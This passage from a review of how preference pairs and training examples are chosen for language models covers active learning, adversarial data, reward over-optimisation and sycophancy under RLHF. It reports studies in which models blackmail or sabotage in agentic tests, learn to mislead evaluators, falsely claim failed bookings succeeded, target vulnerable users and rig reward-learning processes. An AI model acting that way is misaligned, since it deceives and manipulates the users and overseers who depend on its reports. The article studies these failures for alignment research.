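| DPO on everything | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Gao and colleagues' method: drop them | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO: imitate the preferred answer | 14.4% | 16.6% |

MixDPO is clearly ahead on one benchmark and behind on the other. Its performance also depends heavily on how many pairs the developer classes as hard. The 14.4% win rate came from classing about 7,400 of 61,000 pairs as hard. When Pang and colleagues raised that number to about 18,700, the win rate fell to 6.5%, and when they classed half the dataset as hard, it fell to 3.8%, the same as before preference training. This fits the results on delta learning, because a model that imitates half of the preferred answers no longer learns from the contrast in those pairs.

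Pang and colleagues didn't test whether larger models can use harder pairs. A small rating gap also isn't the same as a high training error, since two answers can have very different ratings for a reason that a small model can't recognise. The results therefore suggest a use for near-ties but don't show whether some pairs are too hard for small models.

### Examples that give reasons

All of these methods choose among answers to given prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies which situations the examples should cover and what the answers should explain. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model acts as an agent in a fictional company and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so, averaged over the three kinds of test.

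| Added training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows little improvement for some 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and all showed the right action. Kutasov and colleagues also tried keeping the examples that scored highest with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF at the time, and the result was even worse. They concluded that this model's scores were unreliable for such situations. A curator who selects examples with a flawed reward model passes the model's flaws on to the learner.

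Training on the test-like dilemmas didn't improve results on separate automated audits, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the advice examples did, although they were only ordinary conversations in which the user had to make the difficult choice. The model trained on advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour in the audits among the models in that comparison.

The 28-fold reduction from 85 million tokens to three million involved improving the answers as well as choosing better situations. Claude rewrote each advice answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, so most of the benefit on these tests depended on the quality of the answers.

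Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on material even less similar to the tests, namely generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### What this means for choosing pairs

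Most of this training used imitation of chat transcripts or ordinary training on documents, and little of it used preference pairs. It is still relevant to choosing pairs, because a teacher has to choose the situations and answers before anyone can compare the answers. When the situations are similar, more than one rule can fit the examples, whether the model learns from imitation or comparisons. If every example shows an agent refusing to blackmail an engineer, the rule "don't blackmail in stories like this" fits as well as "don't undermine people's oversight".

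The advice conversations resemble the second house in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, which differed from the first in every irrelevant feature. The conversations change the setting, the task and who faces the choice, but keep the principle. A teacher choosing preference pairs could likewise use prompts about very different situations. To teach reasons, the teacher could pair two answers that both refuse to blackmail and differ only in how well they explain the refusal. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test such pairs, but they report that the same prompts had similar effects when they used them for reinforcement learning.

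OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result for training on documents before the final training stages. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. The model and documents differed from Anthropic's, so both results can be right, but document training evidently doesn't work in every setting.

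Anthropic's researchers have also become more cautious. *Teaching Claude Why* drew on experiments with older models. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice examples are therefore stronger evidence that curated sets differ in how well they generalise than that any of them generalises well enough.

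### No trial on an equal budget

None of these studies compares models trained on a human curator's examples with models trained on queries the learner picked, under the same budget. Geng and colleagues compared two curated datasets, both Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues worked with pairs that already had labels, and Kutasov and colleagues compared different sets of their own examples. *ActiveUltraFeedback* comes closest because it compared a fixed pairing of a small and a large model with rules based on the learner's uncertainty, but no person chose those pairs.

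An equal number of labels wouldn't make such a trial fair either, because people take much longer to come up with an example than to answer a learner's question, as Suh and colleagues found with car prices. The budget would have to include people's time as well as the number of pairs.

AI agents may also be able to act as curators. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI designs did better than the human ones, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for. Unlike a curator who writes a dataset once, the agents could repeatedly train a model, check its scores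 and learn from the results. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve their results.

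## Finding and teaching rare cases

A model can raise its average score and still mishandle one kind of request in a thousand. Rare cases also change how learners compare with teachers. A learner that picks its own questions usually needs many fewer labels, but Dasgupta (2005) proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that this advantage can disappear when the target has a rare exception. His example uses points on a circle, but the same argument applies to preferences.

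### One exception among 1,000 kinds of request

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 equally common kinds of request. People prefer the more detailed of two answers for every kind except perhaps one, such as messages from someone in an emergency. A label on a pair of answers to one kind of request shows whether that kind is the exception, but reveals nothing about the other 999. If the learner knows that there is exactly one exception, it has to try about 500 kinds on average to find it. A better rule for choosing which kind to try next doesn't help, because all the untried kinds look equally likely to be the exception.

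A teacher who knows the exception can show it with a single pair. That pair removes about ten bits of uncertainty, while the learner's first question removes only 0.011 bits on average.

If there is no exception, the teacher loses this advantage. Each pair rules out only one possible exception, so even the best teacher has to show all 1,000 kinds, as in Goldman and Kearns's worst case. A teacher therefore helps only with the exceptions they know about. If they overlook one, every example can be correct and the learner will still get that kind of request wrong.

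The number of questions a learner needs depends on how rare the exception is. If people want short answers in 100 of the 1,000 kinds, a learner that tries kinds at random will find one after about ten questions. Dasgupta also describes a case where a learner can find even a rare exception quickly, because the pool contains a few unusual items that divide the candidates in half. Here, the learner would ask whether the exception is among a given 500 kinds, and ten questions that each halve the remaining candidates would be enough to find it. Comparing two answers to one request can't halve the candidates, but open questions like those GPT-4 generated in Li and colleagues' trial might come close.

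### Why a confident learner misses whole groups

The learner in this example treats every untried kind as uncertain, but many practical learners keep only their current best guess and ask about the cases closest to its boundary. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows how such a learner can permanently overlook part of the data. In a version with preferences, the learner sorts requests by how dangerous they look and tries to find the point beyond which people prefer a cautious answer to a full one.

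| Group, from harmless-looking to dangerous-looking | Share of requests | Answer people prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | full |
| Second | 5% | cautious |
| Third | 5% | full in the first half, cautious in the second |
| Fourth | 45% | cautious |

If the learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. In Dasgupta's example, the learner then puts its limit between them, in the third group. It is least sure about requests near the limit, so it chooses all its later examples from that group. It is wrong about the entire second group, which is 5% of all requests, but never chooses examples from it because it is confident about them. A limit just before the second group would halve the error to 2.5%, but the learner won't find it no matter how many labels it gets.

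A learner can avoid this by keeping its whole version space and asking about requests on which at least two of the remaining limits disagree. After the first ten labels, any limit between the two large groups still fits the labels, so the learner will ask about the second group.

Developers can only approximate this with a large reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives a score but no measure of its uncertainty. Training also treats a choice the rater was 51% sure of like one they were 99% sure of, which makes the model's predicted probabilities less reliable. An ensemble doesn't fully solve this, because all its models may be confidently wrong about a group the labels don't cover.

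There is some direct evidence that reward models are overconfident. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate how likely a partly finished solution is to end in a correct answer. These models consistently overestimated that likelihood, especially when a weaker model was writing the solution. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) suggests that overconfidence is a particular problem in rare situations, because the parts of a reward model that handle them get little training. This is plausible, but the paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure the effect.

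The clearest measurements of missed groups come from older work on sorting documents. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) report in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* that after 100 rounds of questions, the learner had missed groups containing about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection. They then tested 43 topics, starting with five relevant and five irrelevant documents for each. After 200 rounds on one topic, 83% of the documents the learner flagged were relevant, but it had found 54% of the relevant ones. A classifier trained on every available label found 77%. For four of the rarest topics, the learner found none of the relevant documents in the test set.

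Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to fix this by restricting the learner's questions to documents containing words typical of those already labelled. The share of relevant documents found rose by about 5% in relative terms, with the clearest gains for topics of medium size and no benefit for the rarest.

### Searching instead of labelling

People can also search for rare examples themselves instead of labelling whatever the learner selects. Attenberg and Provost studied this in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), using a system that keeps adverts off web pages with content such as hate speech. The work appeared in 2010 as *Why label when you can search?* They put the share of objectionable pages at between one in 10,000 and one in ten million, depending on the category. Even at one in 1,000, someone would have to label about 30,000 random pages to find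 30 objectionable ones.

One study compared search with random selection and two kinds of learner-chosen queries on six text collections, in which common examples outnumbered rare ones by between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1. Search produced a good classifier with far fewer examples than the other methods. The study then varied the ratio in one collection from 5 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. At the highest ratio, neither random selection nor a learner that asked about the cases it was least certain of could reliably find even one rare example in 10,000 draws.

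The learner also had trouble after getting started. In a collection of newsgroup posts, it did well at first and then stopped improving for a long time. The model was very certain that some groups of rare posts were common, so the learner reached them only after it had used up the posts the model was less certain about.

Finding an example can take longer than labelling one. For the newsgroup posts, search and learner-chosen queries gave about the same improvement for the money when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In Attenberg and Provost's experience, crowd workers could find several hundred rare pages for about twice the cost of labelling the same number. When finding cost eight times as much, the best approach was to search first, then let the learner choose examples once the gains from searching slowed. Similarly, Cakmak and Thomaz's robots did best when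 people gave two examples and then answered questions.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Attenberg and Provost simulated search rather than having people do it. They drew equal numbers of rare and common examples at random from data that already had labels. A person using a search engine finds the cases they can think of words for, and may miss the same unusual groups that the learner misses. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this and suggest tools that steer people away from cases the model already recognises.

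Search also makes it harder to tell how good the model is, since the examples people search for don't represent ordinary use. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found, using simulated users, that searching gave the classifier useful rare examples without making it worse on new text, but that using the same examples to estimate its performance gave biased results. Developers therefore need a separate random sample for testing.

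### A teacher who gives counterexamples

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) works out how much a learner can gain from combining search with its own questions. Suppose the 1,000 kinds of request have a natural order and the exception covers a band of ten neighbouring kinds. The learner can find the band by trying every tenth kind, which takes up to 100 questions. If a teacher first shows it one kind inside the band, it can find both ends by repeated halving in fewer than 20 questions. In general, one example from the band reduces the number of labels needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

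Their algorithm extends this to targets with several bands:

1. The learner starts with the simplest class of rules, which allows no exceptions.
2. It asks the teacher for an example that every remaining rule gets wrong.
3. If the teacher finds one, the learner moves to the simplest class of rules that fits all the labels so far, such as rules with one band.
4. If the teacher finds none, the learner stops if its current error limit is strict enough and otherwise halves the limit.
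5. Unless it has stopped, the learner asks for labels on cases where the remaining rules disagree, then returns to step 2.

In step 2, an example doesn't count if only some of the remaining rules get it wrong. The teacher therefore doesn't have to search for borderline cases, which the learner can find without help. For a target with three bands and an error limit of 0.1%, the teacher searches at most about 13 times.

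The guarantee assumes that the teacher always finds a counterexample when one exists. If the learner starts with no exceptions and the teacher reports finding none, the learner has to rely on that report in place of all 1,000 pairs in the earlier example. A real person may report the same thing because they didn't think of the right kind of request.

### Looking for the current model's failures

In adversarial data collection, people see the current model's output and try to write examples that the model gets wrong. Meta's raters did something similar when they wrote adversarial prompts for *Llama 2*. The best controlled experiments used reading tasks with correct answers instead of preference pairs, but they also tested whether people who can see a model's output will find its weaknesses.

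In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned them to groups. Some workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote ordinary questions without seeing a model. Kaushik and colleagues then trained new models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on about 11,300 questions gave exactly the right answer. For the adversarial questions, workers had tried to fool BERT, a different model.

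| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on any questions meant to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, also built adversarially | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests but worsened them on most of the remaining tests. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave clearly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets.

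The second column is also better than the first on every test except the one in the top row, so keeping only the successful attacks made the data worse. The successful attacks leave out much of what the model already does well. In sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those meant to fool BERT and 50 of those that did. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had less reason to ask about them.

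*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a better result from repeating the process for 20 rounds. Crowd workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model retrained after every round. For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs without using a model.

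Ordinary examples were ahead after the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the data collected against the updated model gave the best result, with 84.4% of answers correct and 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues considered them better value because adding ordinary data had almost stopped improving the model.

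Updating the model accounts for only part of the gain. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three datasets, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with data collected against the fixed model and 85.8% with data collected against the updated one.

The results of the two studies are more consistent than they first appear. Kaushik and colleagues found ordinary data better in a single round, and Wallace and colleagues found the same in their early rounds. When the model is fixed, people can keep exploiting the same few weaknesses. Retraining removes some of these, so people have to look for new ones. Over many rounds, their examples cover more of the task.

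The studies also measured different things. Wallace and colleagues' final dataset had nearly 700 examples for each paragraph, and they tested mainly on those same paragraphs. On two outside datasets, the adversarial data gave no clear advantage over ordinary data or even over the starting model. Kaushik and colleagues had only about three questions per passage and tested mainly on outside data. The results suggest that looking for failures works in a narrow area that people can search thoroughly, such as one type of dangerous request, but doesn't make a model more reliable elsewhere. Developers should therefore mix adversarial examples with ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues found that adding adversarial questions to an existing dataset did less harm than training on them alone.

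### Rare cases in preference data

Reward models are trained on too few judgements to cover every kind of request. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that covering all preferences is impractical, since even large projects collect at most a few hundred thousand judgements. Meta collected more than a million for *Llama 2*, but a random sample of a million requests would still have a 90% chance of missing a kind of request that makes up one in ten million.

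*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models learn mainly from common cases and that models can become too quick to refuse obscure but harmless requests. *UNMASK* (2026) shows how a set of preference pairs could encourage this. It automatically searched RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Melikidze and colleagues used, for superficial features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal identified the preferred answer every time. A model that learned to prefer apologetic refusals would do well on those pairs, but it would also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Because RewardBench 2 is a test set, not a training set, this shows that the pattern exists in preference data but not that it caused the refusals the survey describes.

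To correct a shortcut like this, a teacher has to add pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and developers increasingly use language models to write them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, some of which reverse the usual relationship between model size and quality that Geng and colleagues used. In those pairs, a stronger model answers a slightly altered, off-topic version of the prompt, and a weaker model answers the real one. The weaker model's answer is preferred, so the reward model can't rely on the stronger model's style.

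Language models can also look for failures over several rounds. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for answers that one reward model scores highly but on which two reward models strongly disagree. It adds about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected answers, each paired with an ordinary answer of above-average quality, then trains a new reward model and repeats the search. After two rounds, the search stopped finding failures. Some may have remained, because a search based on disagreement can't find answers that both models overrate with equal confidence. People didn't check the labels, which rest on the assumption that such unusual answers are probably bad.

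*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also adds automatically generated failures to the preference data, but as a supplement to other methods rather than a complete solution. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with explanations instead, and from only 50 pairs of answers it identified six features that a reward model seemed to favour for the wrong reasons, including unnecessary detail and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data designed to counter these features made three reward models more resistant to such biases, with little loss of general ability. So when a shortcut is known, a few examples chosen to counter it can replace many random ones.

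### What people don't think to look for

People choose where to search, so the data can miss cases they overlook. The people in Khan and colleagues' experiment didn't start with borderline photos, even though they knew where the border was. A teacher who has never seen a certain kind of request knows much less about where to look. Experts such as the scholars who wrote prompts for Sencar and colleagues can extend the search, but only into areas they know.

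An automated search can find biases that people miss. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a system to test seven language models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The system used a language model to suggest features that might affect the decisions, then changed one feature at a time to see whether the decisions changed. It found the effects of gender, race, religion and ethnicity that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It also found previously unknown effects, including those of Spanish fluency and formal writing, which the models didn't mention in their reasoning.

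This automated search can test only what a language model suggests, and the model may share blind spots with the people whose writing it learned from. *BiasScope* (2026) searched for biases in models that judge answers and found fewer in the larger models of one family. It attributes this to more stable judgements, but the larger models' biases could also be harder for the search to detect.

If people check the model's answers to 3,000 randomly drawn requests and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. This holds even for kinds of failure that nobody predicted, as long as people recognise a failure when they see one. But the estimate covers only how often the model fails. A failure that affects one request in 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample, and it could still do serious harm in a system that answers millions of requests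 a day.

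## How the choice of examples can be exploited

A badly chosen set of comparisons usually wastes labels or misses cases. It can also bias the learned reward, which is more worrying if whoever chose the comparisons benefits. A learner can influence the labels it trains on, and a teacher can teach the wrong goal, by mistake or on purpose. A policy can also exploit the reward model's errors in cases that no example covers.

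### Learning processes that a learner can rig

Christiano and colleagues' system requested a label when its reward models disagreed about two clips, and it gained nothing from one answer over the other. A system that earns reward for achieving a goal while it is still learning that goal can gain more from one answer than from another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to choose and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so a child who aims to be a banker gets 10 points, while one who aims to be a doctor gets 1.

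A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not change. Any other process is influenceable. The child's case can be any of these, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
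|---|---|---|
| The same thing, banker or doctor with equal odds | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Banker or doctor with equal odds, independently of each other | Influenceable but not riggable | Can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Riggable | Decides the answer |

In the last case, the child does best by asking the mother, even if asking her loses the child a point whatever the goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Asking the father would have been better for a future banker and for a future doctor, so the child gives up a point by either standard to get the easier goal.

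Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with the same choices. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Without asking, it gave equal weight to the banker and doctor goals, so it went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by that mixed goal but −0.1 by the doctor goal, which was the correct one.

A process that is influenceable but not riggable can still go wrong. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it aims for black to win when it plays white, and for white to win when it plays black. If it does, each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent now has to make its own side lose, which is much easier.

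To prevent rigging, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if the agent hadn't interfered. Suppose an agent is told to follow whatever instructions an envelope contains an hour from now. It could write those instructions itself. If the goal is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing them achieves nothing. But developers have to settle this definition in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that an agent could rig almost any process that people can modify while it runs.

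### Why honest answers leave nothing to steer

A learner that chooses its own comparisons resembles the child only if its choice of question can bias the result. With honest answers and a correct model of how people give them, it can't. Suppose the table-laying robot is 60% sure that the diner cares more about nearness than space. If that is true, the diner picks layout A 90% of the time, and if not, 30% of the time. The robot therefore expects the answer A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. Its belief will rise to 82% after that answer and fall to 18% after the other, and the average is

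0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18 = 0.60

which is where it started. The same is true of any other question, because the average of the updated beliefs always equals the current one.

Someone who already knows what the diner wants can predict more than the robot can. Honest answers move the robot's belief towards the truth on average, whatever the question, so the choice of question affects how fast the robot learns but not what it learns in the end.

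### When raters err in a predictable direction

This protection disappears if raters misjudge certain pairs in a consistent direction and the learner treats their answers as unbiased. Suppose an assistant is learning whether users who hold a mistaken belief want it to correct them or agree with them, and they in fact want to be corrected. A blunt pair consists of a flat contradiction and an enthusiastic endorsement, while a mild pair consists of a tactful correction and an answer that doesn't mention the mistake. Raters judge mild pairs as the learner expects, but blunt contradictions put them off.

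| | Blunt pairs | Mild pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 20% | 80% |
| Raters who should pick the correction, according to the learner, if users want one | 80% | 65% |
| The same figure if users want agreement | 20% | 35% |
| Raters who actually pick the correction | 40% | 65% |
| Information the learner expects from one label, starting from even odds | 0.28 bits | 0.07 bits |

A learner that maximises information gain always picks blunt pairs, because they seem to separate the two possibilities best. Each label on a blunt pair multiplies or divides the odds that users want agreement by four. About six of every ten labels favour agreement and four favour correction, so ten labels typically multiply the odds by 16. After 50 labels, the odds are typically about a million to one in favour of the wrong conclusion.

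Random selection would typically draw 10 blunt pairs and 40 mild ones. The blunt pairs double the odds in favour of agreement four times, while the mild pairs double the odds in favour of correction almost 11 times. The learner ends up about 100 to one in favour of the right conclusion. The same raters label the pairs in both cases, and only the choice of pairs differs.

This example does not depend on the learner favoring a particular answer. If the system also gets more reward when users want agreement, and can predict how raters err, the process becomes riggable, meaning that the system can steer what it learns by choosing which pair to ask about. Starting from 50%, one label on a blunt pair raises the belief that users want agreement to 56% on average, while one label on a mild pair lowers it to 45.5%.

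Asking more people doesn't help if they share the bias. On blunt pairs, a single rater picks the endorsement 60% of the time, while the majority of nine independent raters picks it 73% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly points out that if the conditions in which raters work affect them all in the same way, checks that rely on agreement between raters won't remove the bias.

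### From a small tilt to a sycophantic model

Training a policy can turn a modest bias into a large one. If raters pick the endorsement over the correction 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the endorsement a reward 0.41 higher. With a β of 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of an endorsement over a correction by 58. A model that endorsed the mistake 20% of the time before training would do so 94% of the time afterwards.

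Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training pressure increases sycophancy if the reward model scores endorsements of a user's false belief higher than corrections on average. Under heavier pressure, a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can be enough. The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so balancing a dataset between opposing political views doesn't remove it.

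Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 endorsements and 64 corrections of that answer for each question. Public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

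They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception in it. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* labelled answers to their own prompts, as do ordinary users who rate a chatbot's replies. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but having someone else label the answers is a simple precaution.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. If every endorsement scores 0.41 higher than every correction, the penalty is 0.41. The method needs a reliable detector of endorsements, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

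### Do models learn to mislead raters?

A policy can affect the comparisons without choosing them. In on-policy training it writes both answers, so it can drift towards answers that raters can't judge properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known trial with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program.

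After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the output, but its accuracy barely improved. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The story model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model produced less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

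In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the story experiment. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not determine whether the answer was right.

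When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, however, so the older model or another detail of the setup must have contributed to that pattern. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human trial. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but they didn't test how much that mattered.

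The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about the case in which the reward model can't check an answer and the policy can't work it out, because the policy can then learn only to persuade. Carroll accepts in the critique that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and is also a co-author of the next study, which finds a similar danger with user feedback.

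*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those habits, but the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

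Two countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on standard safety benchmarks but changed the harmful behaviour little, even when this data made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking model from lying, but the booking model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

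No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. Feedback from real users has also failed, though in a milder way. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its offline tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. The user test relied on approval, as the training signal did, so it missed the same problem.

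Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks when raters also converse with the model, since their messages reveal something about them. An adaptive teacher who judges progress by talking to the model takes a similar risk.

Developers can also try to make raters behave more as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a driving game in which one clip may collect more points while the other shows a better route to the goal. The usual formula assumes that people add up the points in each clip, but many seem to judge the quality of the decisions. Training people to apply either standard brought their labels much closer to it. The training worked less reliably when they had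 to apply the standard to a new game, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question alone helped in some settings. Such training can correct a mismatch between the standard raters use and the one the model assumes, but it won't help a rater who believes the same false claim as the user.

### Gaining from the reward model's errors

Over-optimisation can occur even if every label is right. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned reward usually keeps rising throughout training, while true quality rises for a time and then often falls.

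When the training examples leave gaps, a system that chooses among more answers is more likely to pick one the reward model badly overrates. Suppose nine in ten candidate answers resemble the training pairs, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The rest are unlike anything in the data and are one point worse, but the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. If the system picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, it ends up with one of the bad ones about one time in eight. With 100 answers this rises to two in three, and with 1,000 it is almost certain.

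A fixed set of examples is the most exposed to this problem, whether a teacher or a learner picked it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists as one weakness of training on fixed comparisons that a curated set can miss failures that appear only in the policy's own output. Fresh on-policy labels, like those in Meta's weekly batches, can reveal these failures.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much this helps. In each of four rounds, they labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy against it. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had true scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model in each round kept positive scores at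 the same distance.

Training the reward model on the labels from all the rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, even though that reward model trained on no more pairs than the first, so the gain can't come from the size of the dataset alone. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from the previous round's version, instead of restarting, often failed to recover from earlier damage. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, so larger ones may need a different number of rounds.

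Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain in theory why fresh pairs are worth more. Their coverage number C measures how badly the starting policy covers the answers the ideal policy would give. If every such answer is at most 1,000 times as likely under the ideal policy, C is at most 1,000. To get within an error ε of the ideal policy, a learner with a fixed set sampled from the starting policy needs a number of labels of order

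C / ε²

in the worst case. One that samples from its current policy in each round needs the larger of

R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

where R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the start. With a C of 1,000, an R of 5 and an error of 0.1, that is 100,000 labels for the fixed set and about 3,900 for on-policy training, ignoring constants. On-policy training still needs a first batch of order C, but each update then makes good answers more common, so the next batch is more informative.

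A curated set can still help. Kim and colleagues prove that C drops out if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set designed before training to cover all the features evenly. Two rounds are then enough. The proof applies to policies built from a weighted sum of known features, and a language model has no list of known features from which to design the set.

The proofs also assume that labels match the true preferences. Kim and colleagues point out that on-policy training otherwise converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. Fresh labels therefore correct errors caused by missing data but not errors that raters make consistently. Fresh labels from a weak automatic judge didn't stop Gemma-2B's answers from shrinking to nothing.

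### A few examples can teach the wrong goal

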